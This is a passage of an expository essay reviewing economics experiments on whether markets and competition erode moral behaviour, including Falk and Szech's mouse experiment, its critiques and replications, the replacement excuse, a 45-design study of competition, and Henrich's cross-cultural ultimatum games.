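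Vaccination also differs from giving blood because it protects the person who gets it. Some people in these trials would have been acting mainly for their own sake, so they had less goodwill to lose. The Swedish researchers also paid for only a single dose. That is a good test of whether one payment discourages the next good deed, but testing Sandel's claim that altruism wastes away without exercise would take years of regular payment.

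## Does trading make people care less about harm to others?

In a market, two people can both gain from a deal that harms someone else, and each can point out that the other wanted it too. If the corrosion view is right, trading should make people more willing to cause this kind of harm. Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013) reports the best-known evidence that it does, from an experiment in Bonn in which people could earn money by letting a laboratory mouse die.

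### The mouse experiment

Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in poisonous gas. The mice in the experiment were left over from animal research and would otherwise have died, so the experiment could only save lives. Some participants then decided on their own whether to take €10 or save a mouse.

Others were assigned to trade. In the two-person version, a "seller" and a "buyer" bargained over how to divide €20. If they agreed, they took their shares and the mouse died; otherwise, they earned nothing and the mouse lived. They played ten rounds, and the researchers carried out the result of one, picked at random. In the larger version, seven buyers and nine sellers traded under similar rules.

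Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 percent took the €10. Of the 36 sellers in two-person trade, 72 percent were willing to accept €10 or less, as were about 76 percent of sellers in the larger market. The average price of a mouse's life in the larger market fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). Because only 36 sellers traded in pairs, the gap between trading in pairs and deciding alone could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 43 percentage points.

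Falk and Szech also tested goods that raise no moral issue, to check whether bargaining leads people to accept less for anything. Szech says in the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013) that trading made little difference for these goods, which suggests that it affected how people treated the mouse in particular.

Falk and Szech offered three explanations in their reply to Luetge and Rusch's (2013) letter to *Science*, *The Systematic Place of Morals in Markets*. Traders see other people trading and may conclude that trading is acceptable. Two people who make a deal can share the guilt. And in a large market, each trader can think that someone else would make the deal anyway. Falk and Szech accept that all three can happen outside markets, such as when a committee makes a decision. Luetge and Rusch had asked which alternative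 to markets would do less moral damage, and the experiment can't show that.

### Was it a market, and did more mice die?

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argue that the results support the opposite conclusion. Most consumers never bargain. They see ordinary chocolate at one price and fair-trade chocolate at another in a supermarket, and pick one. The people who decided alone between €10 and a mouse made a similar choice. So Breyer and Weimann think the people who decided alone were the ones in a typical market, and they behaved better than the people who bargained.

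In their reply, *Institutions and morals* (2015), Falk and Szech say that a supermarket price, unlike an experimenter's offer, results from many people buying and selling, so shoppers can learn from it what others find acceptable. They had also asked some people to decide alone for a list of amounts from €2.50 to €50, and about as many accepted €10 as when it was the only offer. This part of the dispute is mostly about which situation should be called a market. But Breyer and Weimann are right that a result about bargaining may not apply to ordinary shopping.

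They also argue that the number of dead mice matters more than what people were willing to accept. By that measure, two-person trade did almost no extra harm, since 47.7 percent of the mice died, compared with 45.9 percent when people decided alone.

Falk and Szech reply that a trade needs two willing people. If 45.9 percent of people are willing to take €10, both people will be willing in only 21.1 percent of random pairs (0.459 × 0.459), so 47.7 percent is far more than we should expect. Breyer and Weimann object that a pair can also agree on an uneven split. If one person wants at least €4 and the other at least €14, they can share €20 even though the second would refuse €10.

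The objection is correct in principle, but Falk and Szech report that nearly all the two-person deals were at €10 each. For both people to accept €10 in 47.7 percent of pairs, about 69 percent of individuals would have to be willing, which is close to the 72 percent they found. So people do seem to have been more willing to let a mouse die when they were trading. Many mice survived because each deal needed a second person's consent. Fewer survived in the larger market, where traders could look for another partner and made 70 percent of the possible deals.

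Breyer and Weimann's last objection, which turned out to be the most important, was that the two versions differed in several ways at once, including how the price was set, how many people decided and how many rounds they played. Any of these differences could have caused the gap. Falk and Szech answer that researchers can compare travelling by car and by bicycle even though the two differ in many ways. That is reasonable if all the differences are inherent to cars and bicycles, but it would be less convincing if the driver made the trip ten times, the cyclist made it once, and the researchers kept only the driver's fastest time.

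### One round or ten

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir varied trading and repetition separately in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020; published in a journal in 2023). Students in Zurich could share up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they took the money, the researchers would not donate 60 francs to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Almost everyone saw this as a moral choice. When the researchers asked 62 other people how most participants would judge taking the money, 61 said "inappropriate".

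In the trading version, pairs had three minutes to agree on how to divide the 20 francs. In the other version, one member of each pair decided alone whether to accept each possible division. The amount of money and the number of people who could gain were the same in both versions. Some people did this once and others ten times. The table shows how many were willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

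| | One round | Ten rounds, by lowest price | Ten rounds, by median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Trading | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Falk and Szech had in effect compared the top left figure with the middle one in the bottom row. That comparison replicated very well. The two figures were 46.0 and 72.2 percent in their mouse experiment and 41.2 and 74.5 percent here, even though this experiment used a different harm and treated the two traders alike instead of making one a seller. But trading made almost no difference when both groups played the same number of rounds, so the original finding was real but wrongly attributed to the market.

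Part of the effect of repetition arises because the researchers, following Falk and Szech, classified each person by the lowest price they accepted in any of the ten rounds. Suppose someone usually insists on 14 francs but has a 20 percent chance of settling for 8 in any given round. Her chance of being classified as willing to take 10 francs or less is 20 percent with one round but 89 percent with ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰), even though she cares about the patient as much as before.

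A single lapse affects the median of each person's ten prices less than it affects the lowest price. By the median, 57.1 percent of those deciding alone were willing to take 10 francs or less. Repetition had seemed to raise the figure by 28 points, so about 12 of those points came from using the lowest price. The other 16 suggest that people behave somewhat differently when they know they will choose many times.

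This doesn't seem to be because their concern wore down as they played, since the average was stable from round to round. Of the 98 people who decided alone ten times, 41 gave the same answer every time. About 41 percent of those 41 would take 10 francs or less, the same share as among people who chose once. The others' answers varied. If the researchers classified these people by their highest price instead of their lowest, 42 percent would take 10 francs or less.

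Bartling and colleagues suggest that a good deed in one round may have made people feel entitled to a selfish choice in another, which psychologists call moral licensing. Or people may have let themselves be selfish because they expected a chance to make up for it later. The study wasn't designed to test either explanation.

It also can't rule out a modest effect of trading. With about 100 people in each group, the one-round results are compatible with trading raising the share by as much as 14 percentage points or lowering it by as much as 13. Trading can also hide how little someone would have accepted. A person who would have settled for 8 francs but gets an offer of 12 appears to have a price of 12. Bartling and colleagues also counted everyone who would give up the donation for any amount up to 20 francs, and found no significant difference between trading and deciding alone. They say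 they have not shown that markets never erode moral values, only that neither their data nor Falk and Szech's show that markets do.

### What falling prices mean

The price of a mouse's life fell over the ten rounds, which Falk and Szech took as a second reason to think that markets weaken morals. They thought traders saw low prices and came to regard them as acceptable. But there were nine sellers and only seven buyers, and sellers who outnumber buyers usually have to lower their prices whatever they are selling.

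Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Where to look for the morals in markets?*, tested this with 640 students in Innsbruck. A buyer and seller who made a deal divided €21.40 between them. In half of the markets, every deal also cancelled a donation of the same amount to UNICEF for measles vaccines, while deals in the other half harmed nobody.

With six sellers and four buyers, prices fell by about 50 cents a round even when trading harmed no one, and by only about 24 cents a round when trading cancelled donations. Prices rose with six buyers and four sellers, and hardly moved with equal numbers. Falling prices in the mouse market are therefore not evidence of moral decay.

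People showed their concern about the vaccines by trading less. In the harmless markets, they made at least 97 percent of the possible deals. When deals cancelled donations, people in markets with five buyers and five sellers made 67 percent. About 16 percent of people in the markets with donations traded no more than twice in ten rounds, compared with 2 percent in the harmless ones. If people had come to care less as they traded, we would expect trading to increase over time, but it didn't. But Sutter and colleagues didn't have anyone make the same choice alone, so we can't tell whether the traders cared less than they would have outside a market.

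### Paying more for a harmless product

Markets can also let people act on their moral concerns, for example when a shop sells both an ordinary product and a more responsible one. In *Do markets erode social responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a laboratory market in which firms could either make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more and reduce the harm. When the experiment was run in Switzerland, many firms made the less harmful product and many consumers paid extra for it. This preference lasted throughout the experiment.

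Yet consumers showed more concern when they made a comparable choice on their own. In the Swiss sample, they chose the responsible option on average 14 percentage points more often outside the market, though the difference was not significant in every analysis. This is some evidence for the corrosion view. The effect is also about the largest that the one-round leprosy results are consistent with, so the two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest.

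The Tinbergen Institute's *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (2014), a summary of the same research, adds a comparison with China. Chinese and Swiss participants were equally concerned about others outside the market, but harmful products were much more common in the Chinese markets than in the same kind of market in Switzerland. The civilising and corrosion views don't easily explain this difference, but the context view can if people in the two countries have different ideas about what is acceptable in business.

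Later work by Bartling and colleagues suggests that these ideas can change quickly. In experiments reported by the German science news service idw, people in both countries traded more of the fair products after discussing the issue with one another. Discussion did not help if participants could avoid it.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

In most of these experiments, a trader who refused a deal could prevent some harm. In a large market, refusing may achieve nothing because a competitor will make the deal instead. People who fly often, for instance, may tell themselves that somebody else would take the seat, an argument economists call the replacement excuse.

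Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran experiments to see when people use the excuse that if they don't act selfishly, someone else will. According to their 2017 working paper, people did not use this excuse if a social norm clearly condemned the selfish choice. Without such a norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly when they knew that someone else would otherwise do so. In the 2023 version, Bartling and Özdemir say only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

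Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, tested the excuse that someone else would make the trade anyway inside a market, and got a much more worrying result. Five buyers and five sellers traded repeatedly, and every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. The profit a buyer and seller could share fell from €3.80 for the first trades to €0.20 for the last. Each person could trade once per round in one version, up to three times in another, and as often as they liked in a third. Only in the third could a single trader replace everyone else on the same side of the market.

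| Limit per person | Share of possible trades made | People trying to trade for the last 20 cents |
|---|---|---|
| One trade | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three trades | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit | 99.0% | 83% |

In the market without limits, the last fifth of the trades cost UNICEF €4.50 in total and earned the traders 60 cents. When the same participants decided alone, only 9 percent were willing to cancel a donation for 20 cents.

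People in this market broke a norm they recognized. At the end of the experiment, participants in every version rated cancelling a €1.50 donation for €1 as "somewhat socially inappropriate" on average, and the ratings hardly differed between the versions with and without limits. This seems to conflict with Bartling and Özdemir's finding that people don't use the excuse when a norm condemns the choice. The norm may be weaker in a market, where participants rated the same act as slightly less inappropriate than when someone did it alone. Or it may be harder to follow a norm while watching other people break it repeatedly.

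Ziegler and colleagues tested whether the replacement excuse was the cause by telling some traders about an earlier session in which nearly everyone had tried to make a particular late trade, and others about a session in which nobody had. Among traders who could make the first offer, 70 percent of the first group tried to trade, compared with 44 percent of the second.

The result shows that people trade more when they expect others to, but there are two possible reasons. They may think that refusing would be pointless, which is the replacement excuse, or they may be conditional cooperators, who are willing to hold back only if others do. Ziegler and colleagues also asked traders how likely it was that the next trade depended on them. If the excuse explained their behaviour, those who thought the trade didn't depend on them should have traded more, but the answers did not show this pattern.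 The researchers suspect that the question was too hard to answer in the middle of trading. So there is good evidence that removing the limits caused the collapse, but the traders' reasons are less clear.

### Does trading matter when nobody is replaceable?

Ziegler and colleagues also revisited Falk and Szech's disagreement with Bartling and colleagues. They compared traders in the market with one trade per person to people who decided alone for the same number of rounds, so repetition can't explain any difference. In the first round, 49 percent of the people deciding alone gave up a donation for €1.50 or less, compared with 62 percent of the traders. Over four rounds, 59 percent of the people deciding alone and 89 percent of the traders did so at least once.

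The size of the effect is uncertain. The 13-point gap in the first round is not significant at the usual threshold. The 30-point gap over four rounds is significant, but it again counts anyone who accepted a low price even once. This may inflate the figure more for traders, because their profits depended on which deals they got, while the people deciding alone gave nearly the same answers each time. But the first-round figure misses traders who made a very profitable deal and would have settled for less. The researchers also hadn't preregistered this comparison.

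Part of the disagreement is about what to compare trading with. In the leprosy experiment, someone who decided alone to take the money usually also earned some for a partner. An earlier version of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues argues that a simpler choice, about whether to take money for oneself and harm a third party, is a better comparison. If trading makes people care less about harm partly because it helps a partner profit, the leprosy experiment left out that part of the effect. But people in the leprosy experiment were no more willing to take the money in a single choice than people in the mouse experiment, who had no partner, so the partner's earnings probably don't explain much of the disagreement.

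Together, the studies suggest that trading has a small to moderate effect, or possibly none, on how much harm people accept when each person can still prevent some of it. Removing people's ability to prevent harm has a much larger and clearer effect.

### How a few traders can decide the outcome

A market can also do a lot of harm without changing anyone's values. Suppose that eight of ten traders wouldn't cancel a donation at any price, and that the other two, one buyer and one seller, don't care about vaccines. If each person can trade only once, these two make one of the five possible trades, and UNICEF gets the other four donations. If there is no limit per person and the market has room for 15 trades, the two can make all 15, and UNICEF gets nothing. The other eight care just as much in the second market, but their refusal to trade no longer saves any donations.

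Someone who saw only the number of trades would conclude that nobody in the second market cared about the harm. So a market's outcome can be a poor guide to the morals of the people in it. Something similar may happen with flying. According to figures that Ziegler and colleagues cite, 12 percent of American adults take 68 percent of the trips.

Refusing to trade can make no difference even when everyone is limited to one trade. In Sutter and colleagues' markets with six traders on one side and four on the other, each person on the smaller side who refused to trade reduced the number of deals by about one. A refusal on the larger side had almost no effect, because another trader could take that person's place. In the mouse market, two of the nine sellers could have refused every offer without saving any mice.

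The least concerned traders were not the main cause of the collapse in Ziegler and colleagues' unlimited market. The researchers split the traders by how much they had valued the donations at the start. In the less concerned half, 94 percent tried to make the least profitable trades, but so did 72 percent of the more concerned half. The researchers then formed groups only from people with middling concern, and told them so. These groups still made 99.8 percent of the possible trades.

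This shows that a market can collapse without unusually callous traders, but not that such traders are harmless elsewhere. Almost every possible trade happened in the unlimited market anyway, so a few callous people could not have made it much worse. They could matter more in a market where most people resist the replacement excuse, as most did in Bartling and Özdemir's experiments when there was a clear norm.

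The two explanations imply different policies. Banning a few unconcerned traders should help if they do most of the harm, but it may achieve little if others are ready to replace them. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues doubt that dissolving Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, will end the American opioid crisis. They suggest taxing the harmful trade or limiting how much each trader can sell so that refusing to trade makes a difference again. A cap on the total could have the opposite effect on conscientious people. If a government fixes total emissions and lets firms trade permits, someone who pollutes less leaves a permit for somebody else.

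### After the trading stops

In 2013, the environmental law blog Legal Planet objected in *On our reading list* that "erode" suggests a lasting change, which the mouse experiment couldn't show. Ziegler and colleagues did test for a lasting change, though only within a single session. Before and after trading, everyone in their main experiment stated how much money they would want in return for giving up a €1.50 donation. The average was €1.42 at the start. It fell by about 20 cents among people in either of the markets that allowed several trades, and only slightly among those who had traded once per round or decided alone.

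That drop is a spillover, since the second set of choices involved no trading. But it is small compared with what happened in the market without limits, where people cancelled donations for a few cents. The drop was also about the same among people in the market with a limit of three trades, who had shown much more restraint. If behaving selfishly in the market had weakened people's concern for others, we would expect a larger drop among those who had behaved more selfishly. Nobody checked whether the drop lasted until the next day.

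People in the markets that allowed several trades also came away with a worse opinion of one another. They underestimated how much their fellow traders valued the donations when deciding alone, while people who had traded once per round or not at all estimated this more accurately. One participant wrote afterwards that "my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow". The traders may well have acted as selfishly as it seemed, but most would have refused the same few cents if they had been deciding alone.

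## Does competition make people behave worse?

In the mouse market, a seller who refused a low price could lose the sale to another seller. Some of the harm that critics blame on markets may therefore come from competition, which people also face at school, at work and in sport. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of competition with 45 experiments at once.

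Huber and colleagues invited research teams to design an online experiment with one version in which people competed and one in which they didn't. The teams had to pay participants real money, could not deceive them and could take up no more than 15 minutes of their time. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. Huber and colleagues selected 50 at random, and 45 went ahead, because four teams never delivered their software and one design turned out to be impossible to run. In January 2022, 18,123 people took part, about 400 in each design. They were randomly assigned to a design and to one of its two versions.

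The teams tested the question in very different ways. In one design, people solved puzzles for five minutes and earned 10 pence for each correct answer they reported. Those who competed got another 70 pence if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival, so they had an extra reason to lie. In another, people moved sliders on a screen, and in the competitive version the best of 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. A third team handed out symbolic medals for encoding words, then let people pay a little to raise or lower the earnings of others in their group.

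Every team filed its analysis plan in advance, and Huber and colleagues reported all 45 results. The five missing designs dropped out before anyone had data, so publication bias can't have inflated the average the way it probably did for money cues.

### A small average effect

People behaved slightly worse when they competed. The average effect size was −0.086, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. At that size, a random person who did not compete would behave better than a random competitor about 52 percent of the time.

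People behaved significantly worse under competition in seven designs and significantly better in two. The other 36 designs were inconclusive on their own. If competition had made no difference in any design, chance would have produced about one significant result in each direction.

The true average may be even closer to zero. Before seeing any data, each team rated ten of the other designs on how informative they were. The average effect was statistically significant in the lower-rated half of the designs but not in the higher-rated half. This is only weak evidence that better designs show less harm, because an effect is harder to detect with half as many designs, and the link between ratings and effects across all 45 could easily be due to chance. In four designs, noticeably more people quit one version than the other, which could have skewed the results. Without those four, the average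 shrinks to −0.066.

### Why good experiments disagree

With 400 people in a design, chance typically shifts the result by about 0.11 in either direction. The 45 results varied more than that. The extra variation must come from differences between the designs (design heterogeneity), because participants were randomly assigned to designs and Huber and colleagues analysed all the data in the same way.

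Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.169 around an average of −0.085 (the simple average of the 45 results). If they follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

- Lower end: −0.085 − 1.96 × 0.169 = −0.42
- Upper end: −0.085 + 1.96 × 0.169 = +0.25

If another team designed a similar experiment, the true effect of competition in it could plausibly range from a moderate harm to a small benefit. Zero lies 0.085 / 0.169 = 0.50 standard deviations above the average effect, and about 31 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so competition would truly make people behave better in about three designs out of ten.

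Many of those benefits would be tiny. About one design in twenty would have a true benefit of 0.2 or more, while about one in four would have a true harm of at least that size. Even so, if two careful teams each chose a design and recruited so many people that luck played no part, they would get answers in opposite directions about 43 percent of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69).

Solving this problem requires more designs rather than more participants. The table shows how precisely researchers could estimate the average effect of competition if they divided 18,000 participants among different numbers of designs.

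| Designs | People in each design | Margin of error for the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | ±0.33 |
| 5 | 3,600 | ±0.15 |
| 15 | 1,200 | ±0.09 |
| 45 | 400 | ±0.06 |

This is a good reason to be careful with any single famous experiment. Imagine one with 400 people in which competitors behave worse by 0.3. The margin of error from chance is about 0.21, so the effect is probably real in that experiment. As an estimate of what competition does in general, the same result has a margin of about 0.39, which is wide enough to include no effect or a small benefit. An exact replication would make us more confident about the result for that design, but hardly more confident about the effect of competition in general. Huber and colleagues point out that the mouse experiment and its successors each used one design to answer such a broad question.

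The spread of 0.169 applies only to competition. It may well be larger for market labels or payments, because Huber and colleagues' rules made the 45 designs more alike than published experiments usually are. Huber and colleagues also cite a similar project on other psychological hypotheses, in which the standard deviation of true effects averaged about 0.4.

Huber and colleagues examined whether three features of the experimental designs explained differences in their results: what the experiment measured (cheating, donations to charity or generosity to other players), whether winners earned money, and whether behaving badly could help someone win. Together, these explained only about 6 percent of the variation in true effects. The last feature matters most for the corrosion view. In 26 designs, people could improve their chances of winning by behaving badly, so competition gave them a new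 reason to do so. In the other 19, they couldn't, so any effect would be a spillover. The two groups showed no clear difference, though with so few designs a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

The context view predicts that effects will vary, and they did, even among short online experiments with the same kind of participants. But the conditions that seemed most likely to matter explained very little of the variation.

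### Winning and losing

Competition may affect only some of the people who take part, which could explain the small average. *Does competition make us less moral?* (Isler, 2023) describes one of the 45 experiments, run by Isler's team. Pairs of people competed in a number-guessing game, then each played a separate game that measured honesty. People who had competed were slightly less honest overall (d = −0.1), but the difference was not significant. When the team looked at winners and losers separately, only the losers were less honest than people who hadn't competed (d = −0.34).

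Isler calls this result exploratory and says nobody has replicated it yet. The team found it by splitting an inconclusive result into subgroups, as Mellström and Johannesson did with men and women in their blood donor study, so it needs a separate test.

Some earlier evidence suggested the opposite. In 2016, Schurr and Ritov reported that winners were more likely to steal from a new opponent in a later game of chance, perhaps because winning made them feel entitled to more. In *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?* (2022), Colman, Pulford and colleagues point out that these experiments were tiny, each measuring cheating in only 23 to 51 people, and that Schurr and Ritov hadn't randomly assigned people to the comparison group.

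Colman and colleagues ran a preregistered replication with 259 British students. Some competed on an unfamiliar visual task, each unknowingly paired with one of two accomplices who deliberately scored either zero or full marks, so chance decided who won. The students then rolled two dice under a cup and took 25 pence per spot from an envelope. Nobody else could see the dice, but honest students would have taken £1.75 on average. Those who hadn't competed took £2.03, losers £2.04 and winners £2.13, and these differences could easily be due to chance. If losing had the effect that Isler's team found, the losers should have taken about 22 pence more than the students who hadn't competed, but they took only 1 penny more.

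In a second experiment, 275 students tossed a coin ten times at home and reported the number of heads. Winners and losers both reported about 5.7 heads on average. Students who hadn't competed, but whose false claims would also have cost a partner money, reported 5.9. Students in every group cheated a little, and neither winning nor losing seemed to change how much they cheated.

Losing does seem to affect how much people cheat when they are about to compete again. Necker and Paetzel (2022), in *The Effect of Losing and Winning on Cheating and Effort*, had 379 people in Hamburg compete twice at finding pairs of numbers that add up to 10. Participants reported their own scores, and in each round the higher score earned €7.50 and the lower one €2.50. In the first round, the winners claimed about three answers too many and the losers about one. In the second round, both groups claimed about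 two and a half too many.

We would expect some of that change even if losing had no effect, because people who happen to cheat a lot in one round are likely to win it, and many will cheat less the next time. Necker and Paetzel therefore compared people who had behaved similarly in the first round but had been randomly assigned different opponents. In this comparison, losers claimed 1.8 more false answers in the second round than winners did. This estimate could be biased, because the analysis also adjusted for what people believed about their opponents. Necker and Paetzel asked about these beliefs only after both rounds, when losing could already have changed them.

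Other researchers have found similar results. In *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition*, people who competed individually against the same rival twice behaved less ethically after losing than after winning.

Losers may cheat in a rematch simply because they have learned that their opponent reported a higher score, perhaps dishonestly, and that they will need a higher score to win next time. This reaction to the contest needn't carry over to anything else. Colman and colleagues tested for such spillover and found none. Isler's team may have found some, but Giamattei and Werner (2024) note that there is still little evidence on how competition affects honesty in unrelated tasks.

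The effect of winning may also depend on whether people then stand to gain or lose. *The effects of winning experience and gain/loss frames on lying decisions* reports a laboratory experiment in which competition winners lied more when they stood to lose something and less when they stood to gain. If so, a study that tests only losses and a study that tests only gains could reach different conclusions about winners and both be right.

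### Competing for pay in richer and poorer countries

Chen and Reinhart (2025), in *Markets and morality*, studied competition for pay among workers in several countries. In May 2009, they hired 180 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to copy out paragraphs from a Tagalog translation of Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. None of the workers spoke Tagalog. All were paid 10 cents a paragraph for the first three, and half then continued at that rate. The others competed in groups of three, in which the most accurate worker got 30 cents a paragraph and the other two got nothing.

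Afterwards, the workers could donate 10 cents to the Red Cross or Red Crescent. Of those in the contest, 41 percent donated, compared with 51 percent of those paid the fixed rate. This is the study's only direct measure of prosocial behaviour, and the gap could be due to chance.

The clearest result came from a moral puzzle. Half the workers read about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Among workers on the fixed rate, 47 percent found pushing him acceptable, compared with 14 percent of those in the contest. Chen and Reinhart take this to mean that competing made people more committed to moral rules, such as the rule against killing, and less inclined to weigh harms against benefits. When saving the five meant diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, 83 percent of each group approved.

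Chen and Reinhart report that competing strengthened commitment to moral rules in poorer countries and weakened it in richer ones. They suggest that workers in poorer countries may have found the contest unfamiliar or unfair, and that unpleasant feelings tend to make people stick to moral rules. They also connect the result with the history of the debate, in which Montesquieu and others praised the moral effects of commerce when markets were young, and critics became more prominent as Europe grew rich.

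Chen and Reinhart's figures support a fading effect more than a reversal. In their main regression, the effect of competing shrinks as a country's income rises, but it would reach zero only at about $70,000 per person, far above the American level in 2009. About four fifths of the workers were American or Indian, so the comparison is largely between two countries that differ in much more than income. Chen and Reinhart advise caution for this kind of reason.

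The pattern for donations is harder to interpret. In poorer countries, competing increased donations among the more accurate workers and reduced them among the less accurate. In richer countries, Chen and Reinhart found no significant effect. Learning that they had lost can't explain why some workers gave less, because they decided whether to donate before anyone knew who had won.

Even if all these results held up, refusing to push a man off a bridge isn't the same as being kind. Both groups were also paid for their work, so the experiment compared two ways of paying people in a market, rather than a market with something else.

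### What competition shares with markets

Competition and markets often occur together, but either can exist without the other. Runners in a race compete without selling anything, and a village's only shop has no competitors. In a contest for a fixed prize, one person's gain is another's loss, whereas a buyer and a seller usually both gain and can both refuse the deal. Chen and Reinhart cite the sociologist Georg Simmel, who thought competition creates empathy between competitors and third parties, though not among the competitors. Two rival bakers may dislike each other, but both have to think about what their customers want.

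In real markets, people also have some choice about whether to compete. If selfish people were more willing to compete, competitive jobs would attract them, and the people in those jobs would seem ruthless even if competing had changed nobody. Demiral, Mollerstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Competitiveness and Social Preferences*, found little sign that selfish people are more willing. They had 398 people play a dictator game, a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma, then at least five days later choose how much of their pay for doing sums should depend on competing. The most prosocial people put 65 percent of their pay into competition, compared with 58 percent for everyone else. Some of that was competition against their own earlier scores, but the more prosocial people were no less willing to compete against others. This was a low-stakes choice in a university laboratory, so the result may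 not apply to career choices such as going into investment banking.

The biggest difference between the 45 experiments and most real markets is probably reputation. Huber and colleagues required participants to be anonymous to one another, and 15 minutes is too short to build a reputation. The civilising view relies on reputation, since customers can leave a dishonest seller for an honest one. The small harm that Huber and colleagues found is therefore a better guide to a bonus scheme among strangers than to two shops competing for the same regular customers.

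## Are people fairer where markets are more developed?

Nearly everyone in the experiments described so far already lived by buying and selling. To study the effects of long exposure to markets, researchers have to include people who grow, hunt or catch most of their own food. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich began doing this in 1996 by running the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who live by slash-and-burn gardening in the Peruvian Amazon.

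In this game, responders can refuse an offer, which leaves both players with nothing. Students in Pittsburgh, Tokyo, Jerusalem and Ljubljana had played it in much the same way, and average offers in industrial societies are usually between 40 and 50 percent. The Machiguenga offered 26 percent on average, and their most common offer was 15 percent. Responders refused only one of the 21 offers. Henrich then ran the game with graduate students in Los Angeles, who offered 48 percent.

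### Fifteen small societies

One odd result could have been an accident, so twelve field researchers ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. The 564 pairs played for at least a day's wages. *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that the societies' average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to 58 percent. The table shows eight of the societies, starting with the least involved in markets.

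| Society | Main livelihood | Market integration (rank) | Payoffs to cooperation (rank) | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 1.25 | 4 | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | Gardening, foraging | 2.75 | 1 | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | Gardening | 4.5 | 1 | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging, gardening | 4.75 | 3 | 43% | 8 of 30 |
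| Aché, Paraguay | Gardening, foraging | 5 | 6 | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whaling, trade | 9 | 7 | 58% | Not comparable |
| Torguud, Mongolia | Herding | 9 | 2 | 35% | 1 of 10 |
| Orma, Kenya | Herding | 9.25 | 2 | 44% | 2 of 56 |

People often seem to have treated the game like a situation they already knew. When a whaling crew in Lamalera lands a catch, someone divides it into set portions for the crew, the sailmaker and others. Most proposers there split the money equally. Aché hunters leave their kill outside the camp for others to find and share. The Hadza also share meat, but grudgingly, and some hunters wait until dark to sneak it into their shelters. Hadza proposers made low offers, and responders often refused them. The Au refused some offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift in their society puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

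The researchers ranked the societies by standing in a line. Each compared the society they had studied with their neighbours' societies, and they swapped places until nobody needed to move. They did this for market integration and for payoffs to cooperation, meaning how far people depend on working with others outside their close family. They then averaged the market ranking with rankings of settlement size and political complexity, because the three were closely related.

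Together, market integration and payoffs to cooperation accounted for 47 percent of the variation in average offers. An earlier report, *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001), put the figure at 68 percent, using the market ranking without the other two. In the later analysis, market integration by itself accounted for about a fifth of the variation, and payoffs to cooperation for about a third. The Torguud trade far more than the Aché but made much lower offers, although only ten Torguud pairs played.

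Market involvement also did little to predict how much individuals offered within a society. In six societies, wage workers offered about as much as other people, and they clearly offered more only among the Orma. Henrich and colleagues suggest that people learn what is fair from their whole community, so the habits of a few successful traders can spread to neighbours who never trade. That would explain the pattern, but so would some other feature of these societies that encourages both trade and fairness.

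### Counting calories

The second study replaced the line of anthropologists with a measure that other researchers can check. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) calculated the percentage of each household's calories that came from the market instead of its own gardens, herds, hunting or fishing, then averaged this within each community. The average was zero for the Hadza, 1 percent for the Au and 7 percent for the Tsimane, compared with 100 percent in Accra and in a town in Missouri.

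The study had 2,148 participants from 15 populations, ten of them new. At most sites, participants played three games for a day's wages: the ultimatum game, the dictator game, in which the recipient can't refuse, and the third-party punishment game. In the third-party punishment game, one player divides, say, $100 with a second player, and a third player, who has $50, can spend $10 to take $30 from the first. Someone who cared only about money would never do this, so paying to punish suggests that a person objects to the division.

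People in communities that bought more of their food offered more in all three games. The table shows the estimated differences in percentage points of the stake, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the reported standard errors.

| | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Third-party punishment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community buys all its food, compared with none | +17 (10 to 24) | +10 (3 to 17) | +11 (2 to 20) |
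| Follows Christianity or Islam, compared with a local religion or none | +6 (−1 to 13) | +10 (5 to 16) | 0 (−6 to 6) |
| Lowest and highest population averages | 26% and 47% | 25% and 51% | 20% and 43% |

When dividing $100 in a dictator game, someone in a community that buys all its food gives about $17 more than someone in a community that buys none. That is most of the gap between the least and most generous populations. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size, community size and religion.

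Market integration also accounted for 52 percent of the variation between populations in their average dictator offers. Averages smooth out the differences between individuals, however, and all the factors in the analysis together explained only 10 percent of the variation between individual offers. How much food a community buys is therefore useful for predicting its average offer, but it doesn't help much in predicting what any one person there will do.

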